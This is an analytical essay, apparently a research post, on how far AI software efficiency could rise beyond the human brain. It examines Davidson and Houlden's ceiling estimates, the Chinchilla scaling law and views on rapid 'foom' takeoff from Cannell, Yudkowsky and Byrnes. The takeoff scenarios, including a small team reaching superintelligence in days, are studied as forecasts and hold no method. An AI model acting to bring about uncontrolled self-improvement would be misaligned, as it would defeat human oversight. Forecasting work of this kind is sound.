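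Linear programming shows a clearer slowdown. It finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of lorries. Robert Bixby, who created the commercial solver CPLEX, estimated that better algorithms made solvers more than a thousand times faster between the late 1980s and the early 2000s. Thorsten Koch and colleagues found a gain of only about ninefold between 2001 and 2020. They warned that this figure considerably understates progress, because older solvers could not finish many problems in any reasonable time that modern ones solve in seconds. The average covers only problems that both generations can solve. Downward measurements of AI progress have the same weakness.

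Engineers use SAT solvers, which work on problems like 3-SAT, to check chip designs. In 2020, Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider compared modern solvers on 20-year-old computers with 20-year-old solvers on modern computers, and concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware. Much of the improvement since the 1990s comes from recording the cause of each dead end as a new condition so that the search never repeats it. This works because practical problems have structure, but it doesn't remove the exponential worst case.

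Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) traces the progress of 113 families of algorithms using textbooks and more than a thousand research papers. About half of the families had hardly improved, while 14% had improved so much that they changed what computers could practically do. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% of the families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

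A family of algorithms can stop improving because it has reached a proven floor, as comparison sorting nearly did with merge sort in 1945, or because researchers are short of ideas, as happened with matrix multiplication. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that the number of steps need only grow as n^2.81 instead of n^3. By 1990 others had reduced the exponent to 2.376, and over the next 34 years it fell by less than 0.005. A forecaster who fitted a curve to this record in 2024 would have put the limit near 2.37, but OpenAI reported an exponent of 2.25 in a November 2026 preprint. AI research has no proven floor, so a long period without progress could likewise mean that it was near a limit or that researchers were short of ideas.

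These families are also probably a pessimistic guide to AI software, because each solves one fixed problem, while AI researchers can change the data, the training objective and the kind of model. The comparison is more useful for understanding the shape of progress than for estimating how many orders of magnitude to expect.

### Why early growth reveals little about the end

Growth towards a limit often follows a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then flattens. If S is the level of software, K is the ceiling and g is the initial growth rate, the equation is

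dS/dt = g · S · (1 − S/K)

Suppose that software starts at a level of S = 1 and improves sixfold a year, and compare a ceiling 6 OOMs away (K = 10^6) with one 16 OOMs away (K = 10^16). After 2 OOMs of progress, S is 100, and the bracket (1 − S/K) is 0.9999 for the lower ceiling and 1 − 10^-14 for the higher one. Both curves reach this level after about 2.6 years, half an hour apart.

| Years from the start | Software level, ceiling at 10^6 | Software level, ceiling at 10^16 |
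|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 99.99 | 100 |
| 6.4 | 91,000 | 100,000 |
| 7.7 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 9.0 | 909,000 | 10,000,000 |

After 2 OOMs of progress, a researcher would have to measure software efficiency to within 0.01% to tell the ceilings apart, but Ho and colleagues' estimates of a single year's progress differ by a factor of 50. Even after 5 OOMs, the curves are only 9% apart. They separate clearly only when software efficiency is within a factor of a few of the lower ceiling.

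Progress may slow earlier than this. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. If research effort grows steadily, the pace of progress then falls in proportion to the OOMs that remain. After 2 OOMs, the pace would be two thirds of its initial value if the ceiling started 6 OOMs away, and seven eighths if it started 16 OOMs away. In the example, sixfold a year would become 3.3-fold or 4.8-fold, respectively. The difference could be measured in principle, but both rates are well inside the present range of 1 to 50, and research budgets and computation have not grown steadily. A forecaster would also have to know in advance that progress slows in this way.

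Ho and colleagues found that frontier capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the prediction errors that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. On text from OpenAI's own codebase, the error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A field close to its ceiling would be unlikely to speed up like this, although larger training runs and more research effort could hide a slowdown in the underlying algorithms. If progress follows a logistic curve, software with 6 orders of magnitude of improvement left would also show no sign of slowing.

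Finnveden's transistor example shows how little can be inferred about a ceiling from early progress. Transistor prices fell by 8 OOMs. At the average rate of decline, the first 2 took about nine years, and price data up to 1978 would not have shown that another 6 were coming. Davidson's objection that transistors started far behind evolution doesn't apply to progress from ASARA to the brain's efficiency, since by his own estimate AI software will also start 2 to 6 OOMs behind evolution.

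## Which parts of the estimates come from deep learning?

Past progress can't locate the ceiling, so forecasters depend on the comparison with the brain. Some of its inputs describe deep learning rather than learning in general, and a new paradigm could change them. Three questions help to find these inputs:

- Does the input hold for every possible algorithm?
- Could someone have computed it before 2012, when AlexNet's success persuaded many researchers to adopt deep learning?
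- Would it stay the same if a new method followed different scaling laws?

An input that fails on all three counts can still be accurate, but a forecaster has no reason to expect it to hold for a new paradigm.

| Input | Any algorithm? | Before 2012? | New scaling laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's computation, 10^15 FLOP per second | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Learning time, 10^9 seconds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
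| ASARA's training run, 10^28 FLOP | No | No | No |
| Each FLOP equally useful in ASARA and a brain | No | No | No |
| Gain from more training data, 1–5 OOMs | No | No | Only the direction |
| The other six gains beyond the brain, 3–9 OOMs | Partly | Mostly | Mostly |
| Returns to software R&D, r = 1.2 | No | No | No |
| One OOM of effective compute per year | No | No | No |

The last two rows don't enter the ceiling itself, but Davidson and Houlden need them to turn it into a forecast.

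The estimate of the brain's speed depends little on deep learning, because Carlsmith's main method needs only counts of neurons, synapses and signals, which neuroscientists had long before 2012. The brain is also a working learner, so the best possible program must be at least as efficient, whatever its design. The estimates of the six smaller gains are mostly judgements about biology and teaching that an expert could have made in 2010, although part of the gain for biological constraints comes from machines using gradient descent and reusing the same weights in many places.

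### The Chinchilla law applied to the brain

The largest gain, 1 to 5 OOMs from more training data, comes from a scaling law that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to more than 400 Transformers. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (N) and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text (D). The researchers described a model's prediction error, or loss, as

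L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make. The second and third terms are the extra error from the model's limited size and limited training data, respectively. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so with a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a larger model only by using less data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow in about equal proportion. Under an earlier law, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text.

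To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier 280-billion-parameter model. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters, was trained on more than four times as much text, and clearly outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests. The researchers concluded that Gopher and other models of its time were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

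Davidson and Houlden apply the same reasoning to people. They treat the brain's 10^14 synapses as parameters and count one data point per second for 30 years, or 10^9 in all. That gives 100,000 synapses per data point, whereas Chinchilla had 20 data points per parameter. By this standard the brain is extremely undertrained. Reading the gain off a chart suggested more than 5 OOMs. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI then calculated it exactly with code and got 4.5.

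Anyone can repeat the calculation from the published formula. The original paper rounded its coefficients too heavily, but Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered more exact values:

L(N, D) = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

With the brain's numbers, the size term is 0.007 and the data term is 1.121, so the total error is 2.82. The training compute, 6ND, is 6 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 10^24 that Davidson and Houlden estimate for a lifetime of learning. Nearly all the avoidable error comes from a lack of data, so the formula implies that most of the synapses are wasted.

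The next step is to find the Transformer that reaches the same error with the least compute. At that minimum, a 1% increase in size must reduce the error by as much as a 1% increase in data, so 0.3392 times the size term must equal 0.2849 times the data term. The two terms must also add up to 1.128, as they do for the brain, which gives a size term of 0.515 and a data term of 0.613. These correspond to about 350 million parameters (N) and 8.3 billion tokens (D), which take 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP. That is about 35,000 times less than the brain's 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4.5 OOMs.

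The estimated saving depends little on the exact coefficients. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original researchers' fitting program had stopped too early, and their fit to 240 of the training runs gives a saving of 4.7 OOMs. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of text, and its coefficients give 4.6 OOMs.

### A Transformer that matches a brain?

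Taken literally, the calculation implies that a network with 350 million parameters can match a human brain. Hoffmann and colleagues trained networks both smaller and larger than this, and a single H100 chip running at full speed could train one of this size in about five hours. Training GPT-4 took about a million times as much computation, and GPT-4 still could not do the work of a human researcher.

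The formula compares two Transformers, one of which is as large as a human brain and trained on as little data as a brain gets. The larger one is wasteful, as the formula implies, but it doesn't follow that the smaller one is as capable as a person.

The formula predicts error on text, or loss, and two models with the same loss can differ in ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding advances in AI, and that other techniques mostly use the intelligence this produces. Kaplan replies that loss doesn't capture what models learn from reinforcement learning. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a general capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model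 o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. If loss doesn't reliably rank Transformers by ability, it can't be used to show that one of them equals a brain.

The brain also lies far outside the data used to fit the law. It has about 6,000 times as many connections as the largest model in the fit and a fifth as many data points as the smallest run. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula performed badly only for the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, compared with 0.00001 for the brain. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula also predicts poorly when it is fitted to small training runs and applied to larger ones, and that the errors grow with the difference in size. In one test in *Skaling* (2026), the formula's error was about four times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it, while a rival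 formula stayed much more accurate. In another test, the two formulas were almost equally accurate.

Even within deep learning, the best balance between model size and training data depends on the type of model. Diffusion language models, which fill in a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token at a time, need 2.2 to 6.7 times more training data than Chinchilla recommends, according to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025). These models are still neural networks trained by gradient descent on text, and they differ from a Transformer far less than a brain does.

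Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain might follow a completely different scaling law. A more charitable version of their argument assumes that the brain's error follows a formula of the same shape as a Transformer's, but that the brain learns much more from each data point. The table assumes that one second of experience teaches a brain as much as some number of tokens teaches a Transformer. For several such numbers, it shows the least training compute a Transformer would need to match the brain, and how much the brain would gain from a better balance of size and data.

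| Tokens that one second is worth | Matching Transformer (parameters) | Its training run (FLOP) | Gain from a better balance (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^8 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 7 × 10^22 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 6 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^26 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^12 | 10^28 | 0.8 |

Davidson and Houlden's figure of 4.5 OOMs requires the first row's assumption that a Transformer could match a brain with 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP. This is hard to reconcile with their assumption that ASARA needs 10^28 FLOP to match human experts, almost nine OOMs more. If a Transformer needs 10^28 FLOP, as in the last row, the gain from fixing the brain's lack of data is only about sixfold.

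That row attributes the brain's whole advantage to how much it learns from each second, but some of the advantage surely comes from elsewhere, such as what people inherit. Still, a figure of 10,000 or more is plausible, because children learn to speak fluently from tens of millions of words, while language models train on trillions. The better the brain learns from little data, the less it gains from more data.

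### Are brains undertrained under any law?

The argument that the human brain is undertrained doesn't depend on Chinchilla. Animals die too young to keep learning for thousands of years, so the length of a human life isn't evidence of the best way to use a brain's computation. Animals have limited experience, and a large brain helps them learn more from it. An engineer who pays for computation and can supply as much data as necessary would choose a smaller network and train it for longer.

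Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has made a similar observation about people. In an interview in O'Reilly's *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI*, he said we have "many more parameters than we have data points" and mentioned a theory that neurons fire noisily to cope with this. In a television interview that Digital Scholarship reproduces, he said chatbots with about a trillion connections know far more than a person with a hundred trillion. He took this as a sign that chatbots have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections, but a surplus of connections in the brain would also help explain the gap.

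The brain is undertrained even by the standard of the 2020 law, which favoured large models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* notes that GPT-3 used about 1.7 tokens per parameter, close to what that law recommended. The brain's ratio is about 170,000 times lower. Replacing the 2020 law with Chinchilla reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.75 to 4, depending on the size of the training run, so the two laws differ much less from each other than either does from the brain.

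On the other hand, humans evolved brains about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, although such large brains use a great deal of energy and make birth more dangerous. Tripling the number of synapses would have removed only about 0.3% of the brain's avoidable error if one second of experience were worth one token, but about 6% if it were worth 100,000. In the first case, it is hard to see why natural selection would favour such a large brain. The size of the brain is therefore some evidence against the first row of the table, though not proof, because the extra synapses may do other work, such as controlling the hands and the voice.

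It is therefore much clearer that more data would help than how much it would help. The lower end of Davidson and Houlden's range, a factor of ten, rests only on the general argument that short lives limit how much data a brain receives. The upper end, a factor of 100,000, relies on treating a brain as a Transformer trained on too little data for its size.

Whether a model is undertrained also depends on what the developer wants to minimise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers who expect to run a model many times often train a smaller one on far more text, because it takes less compute to run. A limit on training efficiency is therefore based on a different network from the one that would do the most research on a fixed number of chips.

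### ASARA's training run and the value of a FLOP

The assumption that ASARA takes 10^28 FLOP to train rests entirely on deep learning. The figure comes from a forecast of the largest training runs, so it depends on how many chips manufacturers can make and how much developers will spend on them, not on how hard it is to learn to do AI research.

The figure may be too high, since Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. backslashN (2026) adds in a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform*, that this total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replies that the statement covers only most of the models, so the strongest ones, such as Claude Fable and Mythos, could still have had larger training runs.

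The number also applies only to AI that developers build by training. Older chess engines judged positions with rules written by programmers, so their training computation was zero. Davidson and Houlden mention that advanced AI might write knowledge directly into a program instead of having the program learn it. Such a program's training efficiency relative to ASARA would have no finite value, but running it would still take memory and computation.

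Their assumption that a FLOP is equally useful in ASARA and in a brain has a similar weakness. Under Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^28 FLOP produces a network with about 9 × 10^12 parameters. Generating each token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter, or 1.8 × 10^13 FLOP. At the brain's assumed speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, the network could write about 55 tokens a second. If a FLOP is equally useful in both, 55 tokens of ASARA's output are worth one second of an expert's thought. People speak at two or three words a second, so ASARA might well get more from each FLOP than a brain does. A mixture-of-experts design would widen the difference.

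Another kind of AI could have a different relation between the compute needed for training and the compute needed to run it. A system that searched through many possible plans before each decision might take little compute to train and a lot to run. A system that learned continuously, as people do, would have no separate training run to measure. The equal-usefulness assumption therefore can't show how much room for efficiency gains another kind of AI would have.

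### Returns measured on image classifiers

Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r, the returns to software R&D, starts from Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for the training efficiency of image classifiers. They then make five adjustments:

1. They double it to 2.8, because better training efficiency also makes models more capable.
2. They raise it to 4 for improvements after the main training stage, such as fine-tuning and better prompts.
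3. They lower it to 3, because the supply of computation for experiments will stop growing.
4. They lower it to 1.7, because researchers on fixed hardware can't exploit algorithms that work only at new scales.
5. They subtract 0.5 for progress before ASARA arrives, using their estimate of the ceiling.

The evidence for each step comes mainly from deep learning, and the doubling step uses the Chinchilla law again. If model size and training data should grow in proportion, halving the computation needed to train a model makes the model √2 times smaller. Running it then takes √2 times less computation, which is half a doubling of runtime efficiency. The gain in capability adds another one and a half doublings, for a total of two.

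A new paradigm could break this link. If a better method learned more from each example but needed a network of the same size, the extra half doubling would disappear. Since the later adjustments are all proportional, r would fall from 1.2 to 0.9. If the method instead reduced the compute needed for every operation on the network, training and running would improve together, and r would rise to 1.5. One assumption about how networks scale therefore determines whether progress in the simulation initially slows down or speeds up.

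Estimates from other software help little because they measure progress on single problems. Davidson and Houlden list values of r of 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.6 for SAT solvers, all from outside deep learning apart from Stockfish's recent neural network. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes an estimate that uses the growth of labour and computation inside AI companies instead of data on vision models. Allowing for the shortage of computation cuts the returns roughly threefold, to below 1. This evidence is closer to the work that ASARA would do, but it also comes from deep learning.

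### Orders of magnitude and years

The unit used to measure the ceiling also comes from deep learning. Davidson and Houlden's estimate that software could improve by 6 to 16 OOMs upward means that the best possible software, given ASARA's training computation, would be as capable as the older software given 10^6 to 10^16 times more. No one has seen, or ever will see, what today's recipe would do with a training run of 10^44 FLOP.

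Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they convert 6 to 16 OOMs into 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. This assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep adding as much capability as it has in recent years. They acknowledge that the assumption is too optimistic if developers have to spend a large part of their computation on producing good data, and too pessimistic if developers find architectures that scale better.

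Progress may already have sped up. According to Cotra and Denain, the logarithm of OpenAI's prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. If a year of progress means a year at the earlier pace, OpenAI's models would now make seven years of progress every year, and 6 to 16 years of progress would take 10 to 27 months. But the measure covers only OpenAI's own code and leaves out reinforcement learning, which supplied much of the progress in the slower period.

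Davidson and Houlden's main conclusion is that 30 years of progress in one year would take either 30 OOMs of gains beyond ASARA or a paradigm shift that brings massive progress without much increase in effective compute. Under the usual definition of effective compute, the second case can't arise, because massive progress would count as a massive increase in effective compute. The conclusion makes sense only if effective compute means the kind of improvement deep learning has delivered so far.

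### The range without the Chinchilla factor

Without the gain from more training data, the lower ends of the other six ranges multiply to 729 and the upper ends to 9 × 10^8. This reduces the room for efficiency gains beyond the brain from 4–14 orders of magnitude (OOMs) to 3–9. Adding the 2–6 OOMs between ASARA and the brain gives a total of 5–15, compared with the published 6–16.

The published range barely moves because Davidson and Houlden had already cut the top from 14 to 10 OOMs to allow for double counting. Applying a similar allowance to the remaining six gains would bring the top below 9. If the gain from more data is sixfold, as in the last row of the table above, the range above the brain is 3.6 to 9.7 OOMs, close to their 4 to 10. Their final range therefore depends less on Chinchilla than their list of gains suggests, but it holds up only without an allowance for double counting.

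The estimate of how far software could exceed the brain's efficiency depends least on deep learning. If those gains apply to the compute needed to reach human ability, the best program could learn what a person learns with between 10^15 and 10^21 FLOP. This range doesn't require a figure for ASARA or a conversion into years. It still rests mostly on judgement, and removing the deep learning inputs doesn't improve the remaining guesses.

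### The case that the estimate is already neutral

A defender of the method can point out that the brain is not a deep learning system. It has no separate training run, and as far as neuroscientists know it doesn't learn by gradient descent across the whole network. An estimate that starts from the brain therefore starts outside the deep learning paradigm, unlike one extrapolated from the progress of language models. A method that beat deep learning by five OOMs would not contradict the estimate, since Davidson and Houlden already expect human learning to beat ASARA by about four.

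This defence holds for the starting point. It is weaker for the gains beyond the brain's efficiency, because the list contains only improvements that people familiar with today's methods could name, apart from one narrow catch-all category.

The defender can also say that measuring in deep learning computation does not bias the estimated ceiling up or down, as long as deep learning could match any new method with a finite amount of computation. A forecaster can then express the method's power as that amount, just as engineers measure car engines in horsepower without limiting them to what horses can do.

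Estimates expressed in orders of magnitude (OOMs) depend on deep learning because the value of an OOM depends on how deep learning scales, whereas a unit like horsepower is a fixed quantity of power. A new method might need only a tenth of an OOM to deliver a year's worth of progress, or it might need five OOMs. The forecast in years would then be wrong even if the ceiling in OOMs were right. The error could go in either direction, so the unit gives no reason to think that Davidson and Houlden's ceiling is too low.

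Their simulation leaves out both a radical paradigm shift and the possibility that the current paradigm stops yielding progress soon after ASARA arrives, so they expect it to underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions.

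## How much higher could a different kind of AI go?

Davidson and Houlden's simulation leaves out new paradigms, and their list of gains beyond the brain allows a factor of only 3 to 30 for unknown improvements. Whether that is too little depends on how close brains and deep learning already are to the best possible method. Jacob Cannell thinks they are close. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steven Byrnes think there are methods that work far better or need far less compute, and other forecasters fall in between.

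### Cannell's case for little room

Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) argues that AI software is unlikely to become many orders of magnitude more efficient in a sudden jump. Cannell, an engineer who has worked on neuroscience, deep learning and graphics chips, bases this on how technologies mature. In a young field, engineers can often improve a design without giving anything up. Later they reach a frontier where every gain means a loss elsewhere, as when a larger wing gives an aircraft more lift but also more drag. Software can reach such a frontier too. For example, programmers long ago reached the limits of old Atari game consoles, which will never run a modern game engine.

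Cannell thinks that general intelligence has a similar frontier and that brains are near it. Neural circuits evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and distant branches of the animal kingdom ended up with similar solutions. AI researchers then arrived at the same solution, neural networks that approximate Bayesian inference (updating beliefs as evidence comes in). If a radically better design existed, evolution or AI researchers would probably have found it. A rival method would also have to outperform today's networks on chips that manufacturers increasingly design for them.

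He supports this by estimating, from the brain's signals, memory and learning time, that training a network to human level should take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4, which he regarded as an early form of general AI, falls within that range at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Later models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP are far more capable than GPT-4, which fits his range but would also fit a much higher ceiling on efficiency. A system that matched human experts in every field after a training run of 10^22 FLOP would be strong evidence against his view.

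The convergence Cannell describes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two searches were not independent. AI researchers borrowed the idea of neural networks from biology, and Cannell says they copied much of evolution's search. The animal lineages also all have brains made of neurons. Evolution can converge on one design without finding others that work. It produced flapping wings at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, but never propeller-driven flight.

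Critics on LessWrong added that his best evidence about software concerns vision, where the brain recognises objects in close to the fewest possible steps. Animals have depended on sight for hundreds of millions of years, so an efficient visual system doesn't show that people reason efficiently about mathematics or engineering. Stockfish also complicates the Atari example, because its hand-written rules lost to a small neural network on the same ordinary processors.

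Part of the dispute is about energy. Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell replies that the brain sends 10^14 signals a second on 10 watts, which is 10^-13 joules per signal. A millionfold saving would leave about one electronvolt per signal, which he considers too little for reliable computation on any ordinary, irreversible machine.

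The LessWrong writer DaemonicSigil argued that the brain is not close to thermodynamic limits, and the arithmetic gives this some support. Even if reliably erasing a bit takes a whole electronvolt, the brain uses enough energy on each signal to erase about 600,000 bits. Some of that energy goes into pumping ions so that signals can travel along nerve fibres, which a device made of other materials might not need to do. But a software explosion runs on fixed chips, so the brain's energy use matters here only as a clue to how well evolution optimises.

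A commenter on Cannell's earlier post, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, objected that his conclusion assumes an AI with hardware equivalent to a brain, whereas developers can build much more. This is a good objection to his wider argument about takeoff, but it doesn't affect a ceiling defined for fixed hardware.

Another argument for little room is that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to keep bringing much benefit, a view Sotala describes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*. Small measurement errors grow, as in weather forecasts, and predicting further ahead can take exponentially more measurements. This limit would apply to any kind of AI, but Sotala replies that a limit on prediction doesn't imply that people are near it. It also limits only what intelligence can achieve, so it doesn't tell us how little compute software could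 need to provide a given amount of intelligence.

### Yudkowsky on biological quantities

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) criticizes forecasting AI from the brain. Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that biological quantities don't show what a better-designed AI method needs, because the brain and the AI method use their resources differently. For example, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive as soon as computers could draw 20 watts.

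Narrow tasks support his view. By the usual estimate of the brain's speed, a person who takes ten seconds to add two ten-digit numbers uses 10^16 FLOP, while a chip needs one operation. The brain is therefore 16 orders of magnitude less efficient than the best software at that task. The disagreement is about whether science and engineering allow shortcuts of that size.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell replies that a very small network can capture everything about Go, so most of a human brain is wasted on it. AlphaZero also used 5,000 of Google's AI chips and played far more games than any person could in a lifetime, so it didn't learn more from each game than people do. These points weaken AlphaZero as evidence about general intelligence, though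 they also show that the brain falls further short on some tasks than on others.

Yudkowsky makes two further arguments about the brain itself, the first of which concerns its age. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes fuel for cells, may be close to 100% efficient, but evolution has had more than 1.5 billion years to refine it. Neurons are younger, and the brain's software for general intelligence is younger still, so he expects that software to reach less than 1% of the possible efficiency. Cannell answers that animals have had neural networks for half a billion years. The age argument therefore applies better to abstract reasoning, which is recent, than to how synapses learn.

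The second argument is about speed. Neurons can perform only about a hundred sequential steps per second, while a chip can perform a billion. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one by doing its operations one at a time, but a parallel machine can't always imitate a serial one. An algorithm that can use long chains of steps should therefore need fewer operations in total.

Cannell objects that real chips get their speed from working in parallel. An H100 does roughly 500,000 operations per clock cycle, so a program that did only one per cycle would have to use about 500,000 times fewer operations just to finish in the same time. Yudkowsky's point therefore holds if the ceiling is measured in operations, but much of the advantage could disappear if the chips are held fixed. Methods between fully serial and fully parallel could still gain, since a chip can do many operations at once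 and still take far more steps in a row than a brain can in the same time.

Forecasts of AI based on biological quantities have a mixed record, whereas they should have failed if those quantities were irrelevant. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls the record of such forecasts surprisingly good compared with what other people were probably predicting. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's critics were mostly wrong about her assumptions, although her central date, in the 2050s, no longer looks plausible.

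These forecasts suggest that deep learning needs roughly as much computation as a brain, to within a few orders of magnitude, but they don't show that every method does. In Yudkowsky's essay, which is largely an imaginary dialogue, a character speaking for Open Philanthropy similarly concedes that its estimate is a soft upper bound and that a paradigm shift could bring AI sooner. Yudkowsky's argument removes a reason to expect a low software ceiling, but it doesn't support any particular high one, since he gives no figure. If capable automated researchers searched for years and found no method that beats the brain by much, that would be evidence against his view.

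### Byrnes and the brain in a basement

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) defends much of an older scenario in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little computation. Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, expects such a system to come from a new paradigm that learns more like the human cortex than like today's language models. He takes the cortex as proof that such a method exists. People also master new subjects from far less material than a language model is trained on.

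Byrnes's view requires less room for improvement beyond the brain's efficiency than it may seem to. A method that learned exactly as efficiently as a person would be 2 to 6 OOMs ahead of Davidson and Houlden's ASARA, but still below their ceiling. He mainly disagrees with them about how AI would become that efficient. In their simulation, software improves through many doublings, each of which takes research, whereas he thinks a newly discovered paradigm might gain several OOMs at once with only a few researchers.

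The claim about computation is easier to check. At 10^13 FLOP per second, the low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain, a lifetime of learning takes 10^22 FLOP, which one H100 could do in about four months. At 10^15 FLOP per second, it would take a thousand H100s about 12 days. Either would be cheap by the standards of AI companies, and the single H100 would fit in a basement.

These times assume, as Carlsmith's estimates do, that memory doesn't slow the chips down. Cannell estimates that a brain has about 10 terabytes of memory and performs about 10^23 memory operations in a lifetime. A high-end chip has about 100 gigabytes and performs about 10^12 memory operations a second. If a program had to fetch a stored value for every signal, a developer would need a hundred chips just to hold the values, and training it on a thousand chips would take about three years. A team in a basement would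 therefore need a method that uses far fewer connections or far less memory traffic than the brain.

Although the number of researchers is small, neuroscientists have studied the brain for more than a century without working out how the cortex learns. If the method were simple, somebody might have found it by now. A partial answer is that until about 2020 nobody had done a training run close to 10^24 FLOP, the usual estimate for a human lifetime, so researchers couldn't have tested a brain-like method at full scale. This answer gets weaker each year as more groups can afford such runs.

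Progress in language models is also evidence against Byrnes's view. If these models learn to acquire skills continuously and run whole research programmes themselves, a brain-like paradigm will not be necessary for superintelligence. Language models have already produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, but only after training on trillions of words. Their success is therefore weak evidence about whether another method could learn as much from the amount of experience a person gets.

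### A genome of a billion bits

Davidson and Houlden argue that a learning method could beat the brain's because an AI could write an algorithm far more complicated than the genome can encode, a limit they put at about 10^9 bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or 6 × 10^9 bits. But natural selection appears to preserve only around a tenth of the sequence, so 10^9 bits (125 megabytes) is a reasonable allowance for the part that matters.

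The cap shows that some learner capable of human expertise has a short description, at least for a cell that can read it, but not how efficient that learner is. Merge sort takes about a dozen lines of code, and even a much longer program could hardly improve on its number of comparisons. The far slower program that compares every pair of numbers is about as short. The brain's learning algorithm could likewise be close to the limit of efficiency or far below it.

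Program length also doesn't seem to limit current methods. The program that trains a Transformer is a few thousand lines long, or about a million bits excluding standard libraries. That is a thousandth of the limit the genome sets on the length of the brain's learning algorithm, so if longer learning algorithms were better, deep learning programs could grow a thousandfold before reaching even that limit.

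The genome's small size can support either view. Cannell can argue that evolution had ample time to perfect such a short program, and Byrnes can argue that researchers could find it. But 125 megabytes is about three million lines of code, more than a small team could write from scratch, so Byrnes's expectation requires the learning algorithm to occupy only a small part of the genome.

That is likely, since the same genome also has to describe the heart, the liver and the immune system. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, or 7 × 10^7 bits, and most of those differences probably have no effect. Small changes to an existing learner, together with a brain three times as large, were apparently enough to make science possible. This suggests that further small changes could matter a great deal, though it doesn't show how many such changes remain.

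### Knowledge written in directly

Davidson and Houlden also consider writing knowledge directly into a program, which they compare with "good old-fashioned AI", the early approach in which people wrote explicit rules and facts. Such software could start with far more knowledge than a newborn, whose genes hold only a tiny fraction of what the brain's synapses can store.

Training efficiency is a poor measure of such a program, as copying shows. ASARA's network would have about 9 × 10^12 parameters, and copying them would take roughly 10^13 operations, 15 OOMs fewer than the 10^28 FLOP of its training run. This would not be a 15-OOM improvement in AI, because the copy can do nothing new. A meaningful ceiling has to include the computation that produced the knowledge.

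Writing knowledge into a system helps only when it takes less compute than learning it. Suppose an AI expert that runs at the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second takes ten minutes to write and check a page of rules, which uses 6 × 10^17 FLOP. A training run that uses 10^13 FLOP per token could process about 60,000 tokens, or roughly a hundred pages, with the same compute. Writing the page therefore saves compute if a model would otherwise need more than a hundred pages to learn the same thing. That seems plausible for a rarely mentioned technique but unlikely for ordinary grammar, which a model learns while learning everything else. Later systems can also reuse the page without repeating the work.

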